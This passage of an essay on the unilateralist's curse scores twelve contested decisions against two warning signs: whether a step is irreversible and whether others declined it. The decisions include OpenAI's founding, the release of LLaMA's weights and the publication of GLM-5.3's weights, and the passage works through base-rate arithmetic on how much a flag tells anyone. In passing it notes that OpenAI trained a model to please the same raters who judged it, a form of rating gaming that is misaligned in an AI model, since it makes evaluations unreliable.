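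Employees who fear what they are building face a similar choice. Jacob Coxon worked on making models more capable, first at OpenAI and then, from May 2026, at Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic after four months, having become afraid of the models it would train next, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese article about *New York Magazine*'s interviews with eight people who had left AI companies. A photograph in Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026) shows him testifying on 5 October at a New York City Council committee hearing on the risks of AI.

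A researcher who resigns can usually find another job in AI, but may not get back the same influence or access to information. The company can also hire a replacement, so resigning alone doesn't block the work. Speaking out is harder to reverse, since nobody can make people forget a warning, and future employers may remember it. It can be expensive, because companies may make departing staff promise not to criticise them if they want to keep shares they have already earned. But a public warning can reach governments, which can stop several companies at once. One of the eight interviewees had planned to stop taking part, resign and then probably tell people, but had no idea what to do after that.

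Staying is only partly reversible, because an employee can resign later but can't undo the work they have already done. Every month a capabilities researcher stays, the models may become more powerful, and the researcher has more money and friendships to lose by leaving. Anyone who stays to influence the company should therefore decide in advance what would make them leave, and tell someone outside the company who can remind them.

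## Would these rules have flagged past decisions in time?

A founder, an editor or a developer could check for the two warning signs on the day of a decision by asking four questions:

- What would nobody be able to undo a year later at an acceptable cost?
- Who else could take this step, and has anyone declined because they think it would do harm?
- What would we learn by waiting?
- Who has heard the plan and objects to it?

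It is a warning sign if the step can't be undone or if others have declined to take it. Asking about waiting shows whether a pause would be worthwhile, and asking about objections shows whether anyone outside the project has checked its reasoning.

People could ask these questions without recent theory, since Leo Szilard raised most of them with other physicists in 1939. People in AI safety also had the theory early. Bostrom and colleagues wrote the first version of their paper in 2013, and the Effective Altruism Forum reading list *Unilateralist's curse* includes Schubert and Garfinkel's 2017 essay "Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value".

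### Twelve decisions

The table applies the questions to twelve decisions. The columns up to the flag use only what people could have known at the time. A flag is strong if the step was clearly permanent and others had clearly declined it out of caution, and weak if both were at least partly true. Several steps were not meant to lower risk, so they could not backfire in the strict sense. The outcome column therefore covers any harm.

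| Decision | Permanent after a year? | Had others declined? | Would waiting teach anything? | Objection beforehand? | Flag | What happened later | How disputed is the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joliot's team publishes its neutron count, 1939 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong | Scientists alerted the British and German governments | Somewhat: others might soon have published |
| Journals publish the H5N1 papers, 2012 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | None | No publicly known misuse | Somewhat: experts differ on the risk |
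| Founders start OpenAI, 2015 | Partly | Partly | Yes | None known | Weak | More competition to build AGI | Highly |
| *PLOS One* publishes the horsepox paper, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong | No publicly known misuse | Highly: experts differ on the risk |
| Brown students publish their copy of GPT-2, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Strong | Little known harm | Hardly |
| OpenAI researchers publish scaling laws, 2020 | Yes | No | No | None known | None | Companies could plan much larger models | Highly |
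| Founders start Anthropic, 2021 | Partly | Yes | Partly | None known | Weak | More safety research, and reportedly an earlier ChatGPT | Highly |
| OpenAI launches ChatGPT, 2022 | Partly | Partly | No | None known | Weak | Google and Microsoft hurried out chatbots | The rush hardly, its harm highly |
| Meta gives researchers LLaMA's weights, 2023 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Weak | The weights leaked within about a week | The leak not at all, its harm highly |
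| OpenAI's board removes Altman, 2023 | Partly | No | Yes | None known | None | He returned, and three directors lost their seats | The failure hardly, the motive highly |
| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to partners, 2026 | No | No | Yes | None known | None | Partners found thousands of serious flaws | Somewhat: many repairs were slow |
| Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong | Critical flaws surged in October, for unclear reasons | Highly |

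Some of these answers are arguable. OpenAI's founding gets a "partly" on whether others had declined, because MIRI had put safety research ahead of building superhuman AI. But Wei Dai, an early writer on AI risk, disputes that MIRI was holding back, in a comment on *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), a critical history of the field by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher. Dai says MIRI planned to build such a system itself, and that someone who worked there from 2015 to 2017 described it as recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. Other readers disagreed. If Dai is right, OpenAI's founding may not deserve even a weak flag.

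The answer of "partly" for ChatGPT is also uncertain, because OpenAI had heard that Anthropic had an unreleased chatbot but may not have known that Anthropic was holding it back out of caution.

All four strong flags are for publishing a paper or model weights, which people readily recognise as permanent. Two of the four publications have done little or no known harm. The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic and the launch of ChatGPT got only weak flags, though they may have done the most to speed up competition between AI companies. Their most lasting effects were on rivals, and a founder who asks only "could we shut this down?" will overlook those effects.

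The objections column lists no known objection for six cases. A company or a small group made each of those decisions largely in private, so critics may have been silent beforehand only because they had not heard about them.

The flags do not separate good decisions from bad ones very well, whichever side is right about the disputed outcomes. If the critics are right about every disputed case, seven of the eight flagged decisions did harm or raised risk, but so did three of the four unflagged ones. If the defenders are right, none of the flagged decisions did harm or raised risk, while one unflagged decision, the removal of Altman, still failed.

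### Did people miss the warnings or ignore them?

A warning can fail because nobody could have seen it, because nobody asked about it, or because somebody saw it and went ahead anyway. Mythos Preview does not belong in this count because Anthropic's decision was itself to wait. The other eleven decisions divide roughly as follows:

- The warning was not visible in one case, the scaling laws, because nobody was known to be withholding the same result.
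- The warning was visible but apparently nobody asked in four cases: the founding of OpenAI, the launch of ChatGPT, the release of LLaMA and the removal of Altman.
- People saw a warning and overrode it in six cases: Joliot's paper, the H5N1 papers, the horsepox paper, the copy of GPT-2, the founding of Anthropic and the release of GLM-5.3.

Overriding a warning was therefore the most common failure. The count may exaggerate how common it was, because overruled objections often survive in letters or minutes, while questions that nobody asked leave no record. For ChatGPT, the main evidence is that Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, does not clearly remember whether or how the team justified the launch in terms of safety. In a later part of *What just happened?*, he guesses that they thought someone else would do it if they didn't.

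People who override a warning are sometimes right. The Brown students knew why OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 and published their copy anyway, and they seem to have been right that it would do little harm.

People usually went ahead because they believed the step would make little difference, as Joliot's team, Noyce and Evans, and the Brown students all did. Ngo calls a common form of this mistake "jumping down the slippery slope", in which people decide that an outcome is so inevitable that contributing to it hardly matters, and then become one of the main reasons it happens.

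Ngo's clearest numerical example is the $30 million grant that the foundation Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017. OpenAI reportedly received only $133 million in donations, so the grant made up more than 20 per cent of the total. Anyone who judged the grant against the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged would have put its share at 3 per cent, too low by a factor of about seven. The grant also came with a seat on OpenAI's board, so its effect on safety does not depend on the money alone.

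A list of questions would have helped most in the four cases where nobody seems to have asked them. In many of the others, the decision-makers already knew the objection and needed someone independent to check their answer. For example, an outsider can test the claim that "someone else will do it" by asking who, how soon and with what safeguards.

### How much does a flag tell anyone?

A warning sign that appears in most decisions does little to identify the ones that will backfire. Suppose that 30 out of 100 decisions backfire, and that the rule flags 90 per cent of those and 70 per cent of the rest. These figures are illustrative, as nobody has measured the real ones. The rule then flags 27 decisions that backfire and 49 that do not. About 36 per cent of flagged decisions backfire (27 of 76), only slightly more than the 30 per cent for all decisions.

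Only 3 of the 24 unflagged decisions (12.5 per cent) backfire, so with these figures the rule is better at identifying decisions that are probably safe than at identifying dangerous ones.

The right response to a flag depends on how bad a backfire is compared with how good a success is. Without the rule, people should refuse such steps if a backfire is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a success is good. With the rule, this threshold falls to about 1.8 if the step is flagged and rises to 7 if it isn't. A flag therefore changes the right decision from taking the step to refusing it only if the ratio is between 1.8 and 2.3, while the absence of a flag changes it from refusing to taking the step anywhere between 2.3 and 7.

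A stricter rule would give fewer false alarms but miss more bad decisions. Suppose that a rule counting only strong flags picks out 60 per cent of the decisions that backfire and 20 per cent of the others. A flagged decision then has a 56 per cent chance of backfiring, but the rule misses 12 of the 30 bad decisions instead of 3. In the table, a strict rule would miss the founding of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

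People can also combine the flag with other evidence, such as objections from informed people. If such people object beforehand to 60 per cent of the decisions that backfire and 30 per cent of the others, an objection raises a flagged decision's chance of backfiring from 36 to about 52 per cent, provided it adds new information. The chance stays at 36 per cent if the critics object only because the step is permanent and others have declined it, since the flag already takes both facts into account.

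False alarms matter much less if a flag leads to a quick check instead of a refusal. Suppose each check does a twentieth as much harm as a successful step does good, and that checks prevent a third of the backfires and stop no good steps. Checking all 76 flagged decisions would then do as much harm as 3.8 successes do good, but it would prevent 9 backfires, which is worthwhile even if a backfire does only half as much harm as a success does good. But a check that takes a year, or that a determined critic can turn into a veto, would do far more harm.

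### Would the rule have stopped people who were right?

Bostrom and colleagues raise the main historical objection to the principle of conformity themselves. They write that if one "backtests" it on the past, it is not clear that universal adoption would have done more good than harm, because much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries were hostile to them. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers. In the 2013 version of the paper, they also considered Galileo. The principle apparently implies that he should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, an implication they called "embarrassing".

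David Hornbein goes further in *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*. He argues that people are already reluctant to act alone because they want to fit in, are loyal to friends, fear punishment and struggle to find better ways of doing things. A general principle of conformity would add to this reluctance and slow progress in most areas. He accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, need special caution, but thinks people there already understand the dangers and that altruists acting alone are a minor problem. Anyone who wants others to hold back should therefore point to a specific harm.

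However, most of Hornbein's own examples would not get a strong flag. Stanislav Petrov was a Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a computer's warning of American missiles as a false alarm. He acted alone, but he was avoiding an irreversible step. Ignaz Semmelweis wanted doctors to wash their hands, which any hospital could have tried for a month and then stopped. Harriet Tubman helped people escape from slavery, and Oskar Schindler saved Jews from the Holocaust. Most people who could have done the same were afraid, indifferent or on the other side, so their inaction wasn't evidence that rescuing people would do harm.

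Ellsberg is a harder case for the rule. He could not take the documents back once he leaked them, and many people with the same access had kept quiet. But they would have risked prison and their careers by leaking, and a commenter on Hornbein's post points out that most of them had taken part in what the papers revealed. Their silence was therefore weak evidence that a leak would harm the public, so anyone who asks whether others declined also has to ask why.

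That makes the rule fairer to whistleblowers but easier to evade. A founder who wants to go ahead can always decide that everyone who held back was timid or had a conflict of interest. The founder should at least ask some of them for their reasons, which Ellsberg could hardly have done without giving himself away.

The 2013 paper also gives a reason for wanting some groups to cooperate less well. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom can destroy it by leaving. Society is better off if each boss leaves as soon as it suits him, without consulting the others. By the same reasoning, a company's employees should not need a majority of their colleagues to agree before reporting a danger the company is hiding.

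### Does the historical record count against caution?

Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more dramatic. But one enormous success can make up for many small failures, so this doesn't show that the forgotten failures outweigh the successes.

The curse may also have helped by offsetting too much deference to authority. If so, removing only the curse would have made things worse. The 2013 version compares this to putting a new boot on one foot and leaving an old moccasin on the other.

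Whether that applies to AI depends on the kind of solo action. Ngo says that people who worried about AI were for years too afraid to criticise powerful people and companies, so the field probably had too little solo criticism. But the rewards for building and publishing are strong. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, gives an example in a comment on Ngo's history. In early 2023 his group discussed how much better language models might do with a space to write out their thoughts, and decided not to publish. The group got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. A rule that discourages both criticism and building would therefore counter the incentive to build but make the shortage of criticism worse.

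The 2013 paper also suggests that the mavericks may simply have been lucky. That would be implausible if their thousands of gambles were independent, but they may not have been. Suppose a hundred people each had a 40 per cent chance of doing good. If their results were independent, the chance that most of them did good would be about 2 per cent. If their results all depended only on whether new science and technology are good for people overall, the chance would be 40 per cent. In that case, the history of innovation would be like a single bet that paid off, which is not strong evidence that people should keep making it.

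Modern technology may also have made mistakes more dangerous. A commenter on Hornbein's post argues that if the inventor of the machine gun had held back, somebody else would have invented it slightly later, whereas some inventions could now decide whether humanity survives. Another replies that people in every age could have said the same about their own time. Armstrong thinks theory matters most where past experience is least useful. That is reasonable, but it means that history can hardly ever count against the theory.

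The strongest version of this reply is that past mavericks rarely took steps whose effects spread as fast as a released model can. Austin's rabbits took years to spread across Australia, so people had some time to react, though they failed to stop the rabbits. People anywhere in the world could download LLaMA's weights as soon as somebody posted a link. The mavericks' record is therefore a poor guide to releasing a dangerous model, but a better guide to founding a company or publishing an unpopular argument, where other people have time to respond.

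### Can anyone score these decisions fairly?

Nobody seems to have published a test of the two warning signs on AI decisions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview study, asked experts what big mistakes the AI safety community had made and whether the work they favoured could backfire. Their answers cannot show how well the warning signs work, because a list of mistakes leaves out decisions that had the same signs and turned out well.

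Ngo's history is the closest to a published scoring of past decisions. Ngo argues that safety-minded researchers did much of the work that made AI more powerful, including scaling up GPT-3, training models from human feedback and developing ChatGPT's predecessor. He credits Anthropic with holding Claude back before ChatGPT's release. He does not claim to know whether faster progress has been bad for the world. He criticises the researchers because they set out to advance safety faster than AI's abilities and, in his view, did the opposite.

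Sam Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, replied that Ngo had carefully listed the harms but assumed the benefits were close to zero. Today's models mostly don't do the damage they could, and people can read much of their reasoning. Marks thinks safety research deserves some of the credit. He also points out that people overvalue action in hindsight because its effects are easier to see than the effects of holding back. Ngo answered that many things had gone better than expected, but mostly through luck, and that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise.

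Even people who know the technology well disagree about what would have happened. Paul Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo thinks human feedback was essential, and cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred a small model trained with human feedback to a much larger one trained without it. The researcher Beth Barnes told him that this comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because OpenAI had trained the small model to please the same people who judged it.

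Some defences of past decisions are also impossible to refute. People who say that faster early progress prevented a more dangerous jump later can always imagine a world that turned out worse than this one, just as critics can imagine a better one.

A critic also needs to show that a better choice was available. The best candidate in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo, is an agreement between OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to have an independent body test their models, and to stop together when a model crossed a set threshold. But the reply notes that the companies' actual promises used different thresholds, so they would not have stopped at the same time. It also predicts that OpenAI would have joined only under outside pressure, which may have been scarce.

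The accepted account of a decision can also change. Ngo first wrote that Dario Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even the scaling laws paper, then withdrew the claim when readers gave him more evidence. The table above could need similar corrections, since several of its entries rely on anonymous sources or on what people remembered years later.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem than any single entry. People wrote about these twelve decisions because they were important or caused an argument, so quiet decisions that did no harm are missing. Most decisions to keep a dangerous idea private are missing too, because they become known only if somebody mentions them later. For example, Ngo believes that a researcher known as Janus discovered that models do better when asked to reason step by step, but did not publicise it, and that the technique became common more than a year later.

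Twelve cases are also far too few. In the illustration, 36 per cent of flagged decisions backfire and 12.5 per cent of the others do. A researcher would need about 50 flagged decisions and 50 unflagged ones, all with outcomes that people agree on, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large.

Developers could make future decisions easier to score by writing down their reasons in advance. Ngo suggests that people publish the beliefs on which a decision depends, and later admit it if those beliefs prove false. In August 2026, Z.ai could have said how soon it expected another open model to match GLM-5.3, and how many of the flaws it had found would be fixed before it published the weights. Anyone could then have compared those forecasts with the outcome, without working out what would have happened if Z.ai had waited.
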